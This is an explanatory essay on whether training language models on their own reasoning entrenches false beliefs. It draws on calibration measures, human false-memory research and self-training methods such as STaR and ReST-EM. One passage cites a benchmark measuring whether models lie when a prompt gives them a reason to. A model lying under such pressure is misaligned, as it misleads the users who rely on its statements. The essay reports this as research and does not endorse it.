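# Does training on self-generated reasoning entrench confident false beliefs?

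## What would it mean for a model to entrench a false belief?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one word at a time, what comes next. Developers train these models first on text that people wrote and then, often, on text that the models themselves wrote, including the step-by-step reasoning that leads to an answer. Such training can improve a model at little cost, but if some of the reasoning leads to a false answer, training on it might entrench the falsehood. Similarly, people who rehearse a false memory tend to grow surer of it. In a model, entrenchment can mean at least three different changes.

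### From predicted words to trained reasoning

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Models answer questions the same way. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model puts most of its probability on "Charles" and then most of it on "Darwin". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the two. A researcher can estimate this probability by asking the question a hundred times and counting how often the model gives that answer.

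Training changes the probabilities a model assigns to text. In pre-training, the model receives the start of a passage and predicts the next word, and the training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next word more probable (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and receives a reward for the desirable ones. The reward is in practice a number, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable. For mathematics and code, a program can often compute the reward by checking the answer. All of these methods adjust probabilities rather than writing facts directly into the model, and they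 will make a false sentence more probable as readily as a true one.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until it drowns. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube". A reasoning model worked through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly chose the coffee bean, although some of its steps were odd (it described a candle as dark until lit). If a model later trains on text like this that it wrote, the text is self-generated reasoning. In each round of a self-training loop, the model produces answers, some procedure selects or rewards a part of them, and the model trains on the result.

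Reasoning complicates the idea of an answer's probability, because many different chains of steps can end in the same answer. If *q* is the question, *r* a piece of reasoning and *a* the final answer, then

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r),

where the sum runs over every piece of reasoning the model could write. A false answer can therefore gain probability in two ways: the reasoning that leads to it becomes more common, or the answer follows more reliably once that reasoning is on the page. The choice of reasoning matters a good deal. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked repeatedly, after each piece of reasoning, for a probability. About half of the variation in the reported numbers went with which piece of reasoning came before.

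### When a false answer counts as a false belief

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could have beliefs even though it is trained to predict text. They think the common objection that a model only predicts words, and so cannot believe anything, confuses the goal of training with the means by which the trained system reaches it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet it produced humans who form accurate beliefs in some domains. A system trained to predict text might likewise come to represent what is true because doing so helps with prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it an open question whether present models do this. They would call an internal state belief-like to the degree that it is accurate where one would expect accuracy, consistent when the wording changes, uniform across topics, and used by the model to produce its output.

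Most experiments on self-training need only a behavioural definition of belief, which implies nothing about inner experience. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) proposes that a system appears to believe something if it acts as if it were true. A system that believes eagles are birds should give the same answer to "Are eagles birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?", and should get the implications right, for instance that eagles lay eggs. A model's false belief is then a false claim that it asserts consistently across wordings and uses in related tasks. Use matters because a model might only recite the claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F, and then asked it to write code for a smart oven. If the model believes the claim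 in this sense, the wrong temperature should appear in the code.

There is some evidence that the concept of belief is useful for describing models. Smolin and Wilder gave a range of models 16 differently framed prompts about each of several hundred cases, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They estimated a model's degree of belief about each case, a single hidden number, from its responses to some of the prompts, then tried to predict its other responses from that number. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, so the concept describes them less well. All the cases involved judgements under uncertainty about yes-or-no matters, and Smolin and Wilder caution against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence by the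 same mechanisms as humans.

One wrong answer does not meet the definition. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. It would be strange to say that the model believed any of these dates. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" only for arbitrary wrong answers, which change with the random seed. They separate these from errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data. Only the consistent errors are candidates for entrenchment at first, though a self-training loop could in principle turn an arbitrary error into a consistent one.

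A model can also make a false statement in response to pressure. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compare what models say when a prompt gives them a reason to lie with what they say in reply to neutral questions about the same fact. They ask the neutral question three times, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" when the replies conflict. Varying the wording matters because results can change with it. Herrmann and Levinstein report that one method of reading beliefs from a model's internal states scored over 80% on simple statements of common facts, but only 40 to 60% once the set included negated sentences.

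*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) describes a better candidate for a false belief. Python rounds a number that ends in .5 to the nearest even integer, so 54.5 becomes 54. The model tended to round it up to 55, as schoolchildren learn to do, and across a set of such items it gave the school rule's answer on 61% of samples. On neighbouring cases like 55.5, where both rules give 56, it was right 49 times out of 50. The errors occur where the school rule would produce them, which is hard to explain as random guessing. Still, 61% is some way short of 100%, and how consistent the errors must be to count as a false belief is partly a choice.

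### Three kinds of entrenchment

A model could entrench a false belief in any of three ways. It could give the false answer in a larger share of samples. It could become overconfident, attaching more certainty to its answers than their accuracy justifies. Or it could become harder to correct, so that it takes more contrary evidence or more corrective training before the model drops the belief. It is hard to assess a claim that self-training entrenches false beliefs without knowing which of these it refers to.

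In an invented example, the Harrow Bridge opened in 1931, but a model usually answers 1913. The question belongs to a batch of 100 similar ones, because a single answer is either right or wrong, and we can judge whether 60% confidence was suitable only over many answers. We correct the model by adding notes to the prompt, each giving the right date, until it answers 1931 more often than 1913.

| State of the model | Samples out of 100 giving 1913 / 1931 | Average confidence over the batch | Accuracy over the batch | Notes needed |
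|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 / 30 | 60% | 60% | 2 |
| Only more probable | 80 / 10 | 80% | 80% | 2 |
| Only overconfident | 60 / 30 | 80% | 60% | 2 |
| Only harder to correct | 60 / 30 | 60% | 60% | 6 |

In the "only more probable" case, the model has improved overall. Its accuracy has risen as much as its confidence, but it still gets 20 questions wrong, including the one about the bridge, and the false date of 1913 now comes up 80 times instead of 60. In the overconfident case, the false date is no more frequent than before, but the model reports 80% confidence for a batch of answers of which 60% are right. In the last case, the difference appears only when somebody tries to correct the model.

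Real cases will be less tidy, because an answer that starts with higher odds should often take more evidence to overturn. Suppose each note halves the odds of 1913 against 1931. If the odds start at 60 to 30, or 2 to 1, one note makes them even and a second puts 1931 ahead. If they start at 80 to 10, or 8 to 1, it takes four notes to put 1931 ahead. In general, if each note divides the odds by *k*, a false answer that starts with odds *O* takes more than log *O* / log *k* notes to overturn. For two notes to overturn the more probable false date, as in the table, each note must shift the odds more than it used to. A model may not update this neatly, and one that copies whatever date the prompt contains could switch at once from any starting odds. Under the formula, self-training could make a false answer harder to overturn by raising *O* or by lowering *k*. A lower *k* means the model has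 become less responsive to evidence, which is a separate change from a higher starting probability and arguably more worrying.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives a reason to expect that beliefs a model holds with equal confidence can differ in how well they withstand challenge. A model may give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes the Oslo belief more fragile. The experiments compared beliefs matched on probability. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, the beliefs with less support from the model's other commitments changed more under repeated challenge.

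How a belief is corrected also matters. A note in the prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that each new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. A model that accepts 1931 in one conversation can therefore return to 1913 in the next. Corrective training changes the parameters, so its effect can last. A belief might yield easily to one kind of correction and strongly resist the other, so researchers measuring resistance have to specify which kind they used.

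### Calibration, temperature and discrimination

Researchers measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to its answer, the share of its samples that agree, or a confidence figure it includes in its response. Any of these measures can be good or bad in more than one way. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines confidence as calibrated if answers with confidence *p* are correct about a fraction *p* of the time, and as discriminative if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than incorrect ones.

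If a model answers five yes-or-no questions with 80% confidence and gets four right, then answers another five with 60% confidence and gets three right, it is perfectly calibrated, because each level of confidence matches the share of correct answers at that level. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It can be measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. In this example, the seven right answers and three wrong ones form 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 3, so the AUROC is 13/21, or 0.62. A score of 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every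 wrong one.

If training makes the model surer of everything, raising 80% to 94% and 60% to 69% without changing the answers, average confidence rises to about 82% while accuracy stays at 70%. The AUROC is also unchanged, because ranking the answers by confidence gives the same order. The training has changed the confidence temperature, which is the term Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) use in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* for how confident a model is overall. Temperature scaling can correct this by dividing all the model's logits, the raw scores it computes before turning them into probabilities, by a single number. Here, dividing by 2 restores the original 80% and 60%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes the usual way to find the number, which is to try values on a separate set of questions and keep the one with the smallest expected calibration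 error. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. It is zero for the original model and about 0.12 for the surer one.

Discrimination can fail even when average confidence matches accuracy. Suppose the model again gives five answers at 80% confidence and five at 60%, but gets three of the first group right and four of the second. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, but the AUROC is 8/21, or 0.38, which is worse than chance, and the calibration error is 0.20. Rescaling by a single factor can't fix this, because on yes-or-no questions it moves all the confidences up or down together and never changes their order.

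With three or more options, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by top probability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* treats the AUROC as unaffected by temperature scaling, but Sumit and colleagues correctly warn that scaling need not preserve the ranking across questions. For example, one question might have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 on its three options, and another 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first has the higher top probability. Dividing the logits by one half sharpens both distributions and changes the top probabilities to 0.51 and 0.63, so the second question now ranks higher. The effect may be small in a given experiment, but careful researchers recompute the ranking after rescaling.

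### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match the gold labels, which are answers known to be correct from a source outside the model. Most benchmarks report accuracy, but it barely measures entrenchment. The Harrow Bridge question scores zero in every row of the table. Accuracy over the batch stays at 60% when the model becomes overconfident or harder to correct, and it rises in the one row where the false date becomes more probable.

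The usual scoring rule adds to the problem. Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This favours guessing, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns none. The rule also gives the same mark to a model that picks a birthday at random and misses as to one that returns the same wrong date every time. Sumit and colleagues point out that if self-training leaves accuracy unchanged but makes a model surer of its wrong answers, its users are worse off, and a benchmark that counts only right answers cannot show the change. Accuracy over a hundred questions might even rise by ten points while the model gives each remaining false answer more often. Detecting this would require a record of its answers to individual questions before and after training.

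## What does rehearsal do to false memories in people?

Rehearsal usually helps memory. Students who test themselves on a text tend to remember more of it later than students who reread it, which psychologists call the testing effect. But people can also rehearse something false. A witness to a robbery might tell the police, friends and then a lawyer that the robber wore a brown jacket, when it was green. Psychologists have studied such errors for about fifty years, and in their experiments, recalling or rereading a false detail tends to make people report it more often and with more confidence. However, recalling an error just before learning the right answer can make the error easier to correct.

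### The misinformation effect

Much of this research began with the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus in the early 1970s. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which she and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents. They asked some viewers how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit". Viewers who heard "smashed" gave higher estimates, and a week later they were also more likely to report broken glass, although the films had shown none.

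In the best-known version of the experiment, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978, *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*) showed 195 students 30 colour slides in which a red Datsun turned at a junction and knocked down a pedestrian. About half the students saw the car at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. Everyone then answered 20 questions, one of which mentioned in passing that the Datsun had waited at a stop sign or at a yield sign. For 100 of the students, this was the wrong sign. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before. When the question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly. When it had named the wrong sign, 41% did, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

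That comparison combines the benefit of a true reminder with the harm of a false one. A larger experiment in the same paper, with 648 students, included a group whose question named no sign. Compared with this group, students did better after an accurate question and worse after a misleading one. Without a reminder, up to 87% of students chose correctly straight after the slides, but within two days they were at chance. A misleading question did more harm just before the test, when the original memory had faded, than just after the slides.

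The students might have remembered the right sign but gone along with the questionnaire. To check this, Loftus, Miller and Burns tested another 90 students, then told them that the questionnaire might have named a sign and asked them which sign they had seen and which they had read about. Of the 17 who had read about the wrong sign and then chosen it, only two (12%) reported seeing one sign and reading about the other.

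More recent work suggests a larger role for compliance. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), including Loftus, repeated the 648-student experiment online, using a car accident staged in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often. The effect was smaller but still present when participants chose from four answers and bet points on their confidence, which suggests that some of the original effect came from people reporting what they thought the experimenter wanted.

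Other people seem to have the right memory but distrust it. Szpitalak and Polczyk (2019), in *Inducing resistance to the misinformation effect by means of reinforced self-affirmation*, showed a film of a burglary to 226 pupils aged 15 to 18 and gave some of them a summary with six false details. These misled pupils repeated an average of 3.17 false details, compared with 1.88 among misled pupils who first listed their greatest achievements and received a flattering score on a memory task. The flattery contained no information about the film, so these pupils presumably still had some correct memories that they would otherwise have overruled. This makes a false answer after misinformation weaker evidence of a changed memory than it appears.

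The basic misinformation effect is nonetheless well established. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, puts its average size at g = 0.74. The measure g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The results vary a great deal, so the average is a poor guide to what any one experiment will find. The meta-analysis attributes about 92% of the variation to real differences between experiments rather than chance.

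### Rehearsal without feedback

In most of these experiments, people encounter a false detail once and take one test. Roediger, Jacoby and McDermott (1996), in *Misinformation Effects in Recall*, added a second test to find out how producing a false detail affects later memory. In two experiments, people saw slides of a crime and then received a narrative that contradicted some of the details. The instructions for the first recall test made some people more likely than others to produce the narrative's false details. Two days later, everyone took another test, with instructions to answer only if they were sure they had seen the item in the slides.

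People made the most errors on the second test in the conditions where they had produced the false detail on the first. They were also more likely to say that they remembered the detail occurring, rather than just knowing that it had been there. This is close to a direct demonstration that rehearsal makes a false memory more frequent. The researchers used the instructions to vary how often people produced the false detail, so it is unlikely that the whole result is due to people producing details they already believed.

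Repeated questioning can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Increases in Eyewitness Confidence Resulting from Postevent Questioning* (Shaw, 1996), participants viewed slides, answered forced-choice questions about them, and were then questioned further. The further questioning raised their confidence in wrong answers in all three experiments. It raised their confidence in correct answers only in the first experiment, and it did not improve accuracy in any of them.

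Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, found a similar pattern with free recall. They showed 56 adults a film of an assault and interviewed them immediately and again two weeks later. Half the participants also wrote down everything they could remember four times in between. After each interview, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Repetition slightly raised confidence in incorrect memories (d = 0.27) but not in correct ones. After two weeks, confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

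Both papers attribute the rise in confidence to how easily a memory comes to mind. People cannot directly check whether a memory is accurate, so they rely on cues such as ease of recall, which is reasonable because correct memories tend to come more easily. But repetition makes any memory easier to recall, and incorrect ones have more room to become easier. Gustafsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay in which people saw possible answers to general knowledge questions before attempting them. They later gave the answers they had seen more quickly and confidently, whether right or wrong.

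Recall can affect memory even when what people recall is mostly true. Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009), in *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*, expected an early memory test to protect witnesses from later misinformation. They showed 36 students about 40 minutes of the television thriller *24*. Half the students then answered questions about 24 details, without feedback, and got 63% right. The rest played Tetris. About 25 minutes later, everyone heard a summary of the episode that changed eight of the details. For example, a terrorist in the episode knocks out a flight attendant with a hypodermic syringe, which the summary changed to a chloroform rag.

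On the final test, the students who had taken the early test gave the false version of these details about 20 percentage points more often than the others. The gap was about the same in a second experiment with 60 older adults, and 21 points in a third with 48 students. The effects were large, at roughly 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 standard deviations. In the third experiment, students wrote down everything they remembered for each question, whatever its source. Those who had taken the early test gave the correct detail about as often as the others (54% against 52%), so they had mostly learned the false detail alongside the true one. Chan and colleagues suggest that the early questions drew attention to particular details, which then stood out in the summary. They also found some evidence that recalling a memory makes it temporarily more open to interference.

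It isn't clear how general this result is. The fifty-year meta-analysis found that testing people after the event did not significantly change the size of the misinformation effect. The three experiments also used small groups of 18 to 30 people. The type of test may matter too, since people who recall an event freely, without specific questions, may never mention the details that somebody later misreports.

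A person can also rehearse a falsehood by reading or hearing it several times. O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase...*, pooled 19 results from 12 studies of repeated misinformation and found a moderate effect of repetition (g = 0.38, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.59). They left out studies in which people repeatedly retrieved the falsehood, so this figure applies only to exposure. Most of the studies compared one exposure with two or three, so they don't show whether a tenth would add anything. O'Donnell and colleagues suspect that repetitions spread over weeks, as in a real investigation, would have more effect than three within 20 minutes.

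In the first of their own experiments, 267 students watched part of a television drama about a bank robbery and then read three witness interviews containing false details, such as the wrong name for the bank. On a final test, they chose between the true and false versions, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy on the misleading items was 56% when the false detail appeared in one interview and 46% when it appeared in all three. In the second experiment, with 268 students and filmed interviews, accuracy fell from 61% to 54% with repetition, but a comparison with a different single-exposure group showed no significant effect.

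It made no difference whether the three interviews came from one witness or three. Three independent witnesses should be more convincing than one witness repeating herself, so the students seem to have responded to how familiar the detail felt and ignored how much evidence supported it.

Misinformation also made confidence less predictive of accuracy. In the first experiment, each extra point on a five-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.6 when the interviews had included no false information about the detail, and by about 1.2 when they had. In the second experiment, the figures were 1.6 and 1.3.

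Repetition has a similar effect on beliefs about the world. People rate a plausible statement such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The illusory certainty* combines three experiments with 247 people, who judged statements ten minutes and one week after first seeing some of them. At ten minutes, repetition raised people's confidence in their judgements in all three experiments, whether or not the statements were true.

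### Errors that people produce themselves

In most of the experiments so far, the false detail came from someone else, but people also make errors without any help. After studying a list such as "bed, tired, rest, pillow, dream", many will recall the word "sleep", which was not on it. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, found that people falsely recalled the missing word for 55% of lists. On a later recognition test, they accepted these words about as often as the words they had studied. Recalling a list made people more likely both to remember the words on it later and to falsely remember the missing word.

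People can come to believe answers that they knew they were making up. Ackil and Zaragoza (1998), in *Memorial Consequences of Forced Confabulation*, showed a film clip to schoolchildren and college students and then asked them about events that were not in it. Some had to answer every question, guessing if necessary. A week later, participants of all ages remembered some of their invented events as part of the film, and the children did so more often than the students. Psychologists usually explain such errors as a failure to keep track of where a memory came from, in which the person remembers the answer but forgets that it began as a guess.

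In a 2009 study of forced confabulation, Pezdek, Lam and Sperry found that false answers influenced people's later memory of an event more when someone else had supplied them than when people had made up the answers themselves. Perhaps people who invent an answer have some memory of inventing it, whereas an answer from someone else could be true as far as they know.

Explaining a falsehood may entrench it more than producing it does. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, then told them the cases were invented. People kept believing in the relationship they had read about, and the belief persisted more if they had written an explanation of why it might hold. Someone who has reasoned that firefighters must act boldly in a crisis still has that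 argument after learning that the case histories were fictional.

*Debunking*, a meta-analysis of messages that counter misinformation, found the same tendency in 52 samples with 6,878 people. Misinformation persisted more strongly, and debunking worked less well, when people had generated reasons to support the misinformation. Such comparisons between studies can reflect other differences in method. But together with the firefighter experiments, they are the best evidence that a form of rehearsal can make people's false beliefs harder to correct, as well as more common or more confident.

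### What correction achieves

People often keep relying on information after learning it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *Debunking*, the initial misinformation had very large effects on belief (d between 2.41 and 3.08). Corrections had large effects in the other direction (1.14 to 1.33), but the misinformation still influenced belief considerably afterwards (0.75 to 1.06).

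*Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* reviews one family of theories in which misinformation and its correction both stay in memory and compete when a person tries to answer a question. In these theories, repetition makes the misinformation more familiar, and people tend to give the familiar answer if they cannot recall the context that marked it as false. The theories fit evidence that repeating misinformation increases its continued influence.

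A correction that restates a falsehood also repeats it. O'Donnell and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether this backfires. In some earlier studies, people later misremembered the corrected claim as true, but in more recent ones, corrections that restated the misinformation worked better than those that left it out. Timing may explain the difference, because people in the earlier studies usually saw the claim and its correction together, while people in the later studies received the correction after a delay.

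In *Errors Committed with High Confidence Are Hypercorrected*, Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) found that people were more likely to correct their confident errors than their hesitant ones. They asked people general knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, showed them the correct answers and then tested them again. If confidence made errors resistant to correction, the confident errors would have been corrected least often. A common explanation is that people pay more attention when a correction surprises them, as when someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia learns that it is Canberra.

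But confident errors can return after they are corrected. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) repeated this kind of experiment and tested some people a week later. People were still more likely to have corrected their confident errors than less confident ones. But when they had forgotten the correct answer, they were more likely to return to an error if they had originally been confident in it. We would expect this if the correction competes with the old answer rather than erasing it. A test straight after a correction can therefore make the correction seem more durable than it is.

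Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from errors?*, compared correction after recall with correction after reading. They used sentences that invite a false inference. People who read "The baby stayed awake all night" often recall later that the baby cried all night. In the first experiment, 120 students in Lisbon studied 30 such sentences. Half the students then tried to fill in the missing words from memory. The others read versions that they believed another participant had recalled, half of which were wrong. In each group, half the students saw the original sentence right after each item, and the other half did a sum instead. Everyone then took a final recall test.

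The second experiment ran online with another 120 adults and used a recognition task in the middle phase. Participants either judged for themselves whether a sentence matched the original or read another participant's judgement. The table shows the share of middle-phase errors that participants had corrected by the final test.

| What participants did in the middle phase | Corrected after seeing the original | Corrected without feedback |
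|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: recalled the sentences | 95% | 5% |
| Experiment 1: read another person's version | 63% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: judged the sentences | 67% | 9% |
| Experiment 2: read another person's judgements | 52% | 19% |

Feedback had a large effect on how many errors people corrected, especially when they had made the errors themselves. Among students who recalled the sentences in the first experiment, feedback accounted for 91% of the variation in the number of errors corrected. Without feedback, the rate of false inferences barely changed, from 64% of answers in the middle phase to 67% on the final test.

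The figures without feedback are weak evidence that people hold on to their own errors more than to other people's. A student who recalled a sentence wrongly had usually forgotten the original, while a student who read someone else's wrong version might still have remembered it. Maraver and colleagues conclude that recall without feedback produced more false memories than reading did, but the final error rates in the first experiment were 67% for recall and 63% for reading, and a gap that small could easily be chance with 30 people in each group. With feedback, students corrected a larger share of their own errors than of the errors they had read, which is more impressive because their memory for the sentences they had recalled wrongly was probably worse to begin with.

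Like the experiments with *24*, this one suggests that people learn new information more readily when they have just recalled something. They learned the falsehood better when Chan and colleagues followed recall with a false summary, and the truth better when Maraver and her colleagues followed it with the original sentence. Maraver's team cites earlier work with word lists in which new information after recall increased false memories when it was false and reduced them when it was correct.

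The main limitation is the short delay before the final test, filled by a one-minute distraction in the first experiment and a five-minute one in the second. Confident errors can return within a week, so the 95% figure would probably fall with time. The experiments also did not measure confidence, so they cannot show whether people corrected their surest inferences most readily.

### When rehearsal helps

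Karpicke (2025), a review of research on learning through retrieval, reports that taking a test has large benefits for learning, even without feedback or further study. The benefit depends on what people retrieve. In the assault-film experiment, about three quarters of the statements that Gustafsson and colleagues coded were correct, so witnesses who went over their memories were mostly rehearsing accurate ones. Students in Lisbon who recalled sentences without feedback were right 23% of the time at first and 22% at the end, so they were mostly practising wrong answers.

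Feedback breaks this dependence on the first attempt, but it works much better when it shows learners the correct answer as well as their mistake. Roediger and Butler (2011), in *The critical role of retrieval practice in long-term retention*, note that telling people only whether they were right or wrong is not very helpful, whereas giving the correct answer usually produces robust gains.

The fifty-year meta-analysis of misinformation experiments found that simply warning people after they had encountered the misinformation significantly reduced its effect, presumably because many of them still have the original memory and need only a reason to trust it. A warning would help much less if someone had lost the original memory or never had it.

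The feedback also has to be accurate. In *Interviewing Witnesses*, Zaragoza and colleagues (2001) showed people a film and then made them answer questions about events that had not happened in it. The interviewer, who sounded like someone who knew the answers, told them that some of their invented answers were correct and responded neutrally to others. A week later, people had more false memories of the events the interviewer had confirmed, and they were more confident in them. When the researchers questioned them again a month or more after that, they were also more likely to bring up those events without prompting.

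## How do models train on their own reasoning, and where do errors get in?

In the experiment by Zaragoza and colleagues, people grew surer of answers they had invented when an interviewer told them the answers were correct. In self-training, the rule that selects which of the model's answers go back into training plays a similar role. The main methods differ mostly in this rule. Some compare each answer with a gold label or test it by running code. Others have no outside information about what is true, and select answers by how often the model gives them, how certain it is of them, or how highly it rates them.

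### Checking answers against gold labels

An influential early method comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, which is short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". It needs a set of questions with gold labels and a few worked examples, typically ten. Each round has five steps:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program keeps the reasoning if the answer matches the gold label.
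3. Where the answer was wrong, the program gives the model the right answer as a hint, has it write new reasoning, and keeps the text if it ends in that answer.
4. The program removes the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
5. The program fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on everything it kept, and the result starts the next round.

The rounds continue until performance stops improving. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J got 60.0% right after training on the answers alone. STaR raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them.

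The outside information here is one correct answer per question, with no information about the reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that reasoning is better on average when it leads to the right answer, but they also collected cases where poor reasoning led to the right answer. One question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run up to its home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was "tree". Both the statement about squirrels and the answer are correct, but the answer does not follow from the statement.

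If the dataset's answer is wrong, a hint also makes the model write an argument for the error, much as people in the firefighter experiment explained a fictional relationship. In another of the dataset's questions, Billy buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the dataset's answer is the train station. A model that had seen hints in training wrote that people wait for flights at airports, and that the answer was therefore the train station. The dataset's answer is doubtful, and Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that many of the questions have typos or are ambiguous.

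Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) left hints out of ReST-EM, the method in *Beyond Human Data*, because in early experiments hints substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning. ReST-EM samples many solutions to each problem, keeps the correct ones, fine-tunes the original model on them and repeats. For mathematics, a program compares the answer with the gold label. For programming, it runs tests on the model's code, which checks the whole solution externally but is only as reliable as the tests.

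Zelikman and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When they sampled more varied solutions instead of using hints, they got more right answers with bad reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working eventually became meaningless. The models may explain the disagreement. Singh and colleagues used versions of Google's PaLM 2, which were much more capable than the GPT-J model Zelikman and colleagues used, and so relied less on luck to reach right answers.

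Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, but developers still train models by checking their final answers. According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), leading models such as DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 got much of their skill at mathematics and coding from reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. These 2025 models are the best documented examples of the approach. The model trains continually on fresh attempts rather than in a few large rounds, but a reward for the final answer, like STaR's filter, still misses faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

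### How a false step survives

In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) give an example from a model that they rewarded only for right answers during training. Asked whether water freezes at 0°C, 32°C, 100°C or 212°C, the model correctly chooses 0°C and then explains why the other options are wrong. The explanation is correct that water boils at 100°C and that 212 is the boiling point in Fahrenheit, but it also gives 32 as the boiling point in Fahrenheit, when 32°F is the freezing point.

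The filter compares only the final answer with the gold label. The model's answer about Celsius matches, so the whole text earns the full reward, and training makes every sentence in it more likely, including the false claim about 32°F. Jang and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way could later give such a claim as an answer.

Other attempts at the same question may cancel this effect. Roughly, a false step spreads when it appears in a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose the model answers eight times and gets six right, and the false step appears in three of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. It is then in half of all the answers and half of those that pass the filter, so training on the filtered answers should leave it about as common as before. If it appears in three right answers and no wrong ones, it is in 38% of all the answers but 50%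 of those that pass, so training should make it more common.

This can happen when the false step accompanies a useful habit. The model that Jang and colleagues trained tended to work through every option. Doing so may well have helped it choose, but it also gave the model more chances to produce false statements about the options it rejected.

They measured the effect with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. OpenAI's o4-mini model judged whether the reasoning was correct.

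| Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge | Right answers | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.5% | 79.2% |
| After training on answer correctness | 87.4% | 73.6% |

After training, at least 14% of the responses must have combined a right answer with faulty reasoning, compared with at least 5% before. These figures come from one small model on one set of questions and depend on o4-mini's judgement, but they are the clearest measurement of the problem here because they compare the same model before and after training.

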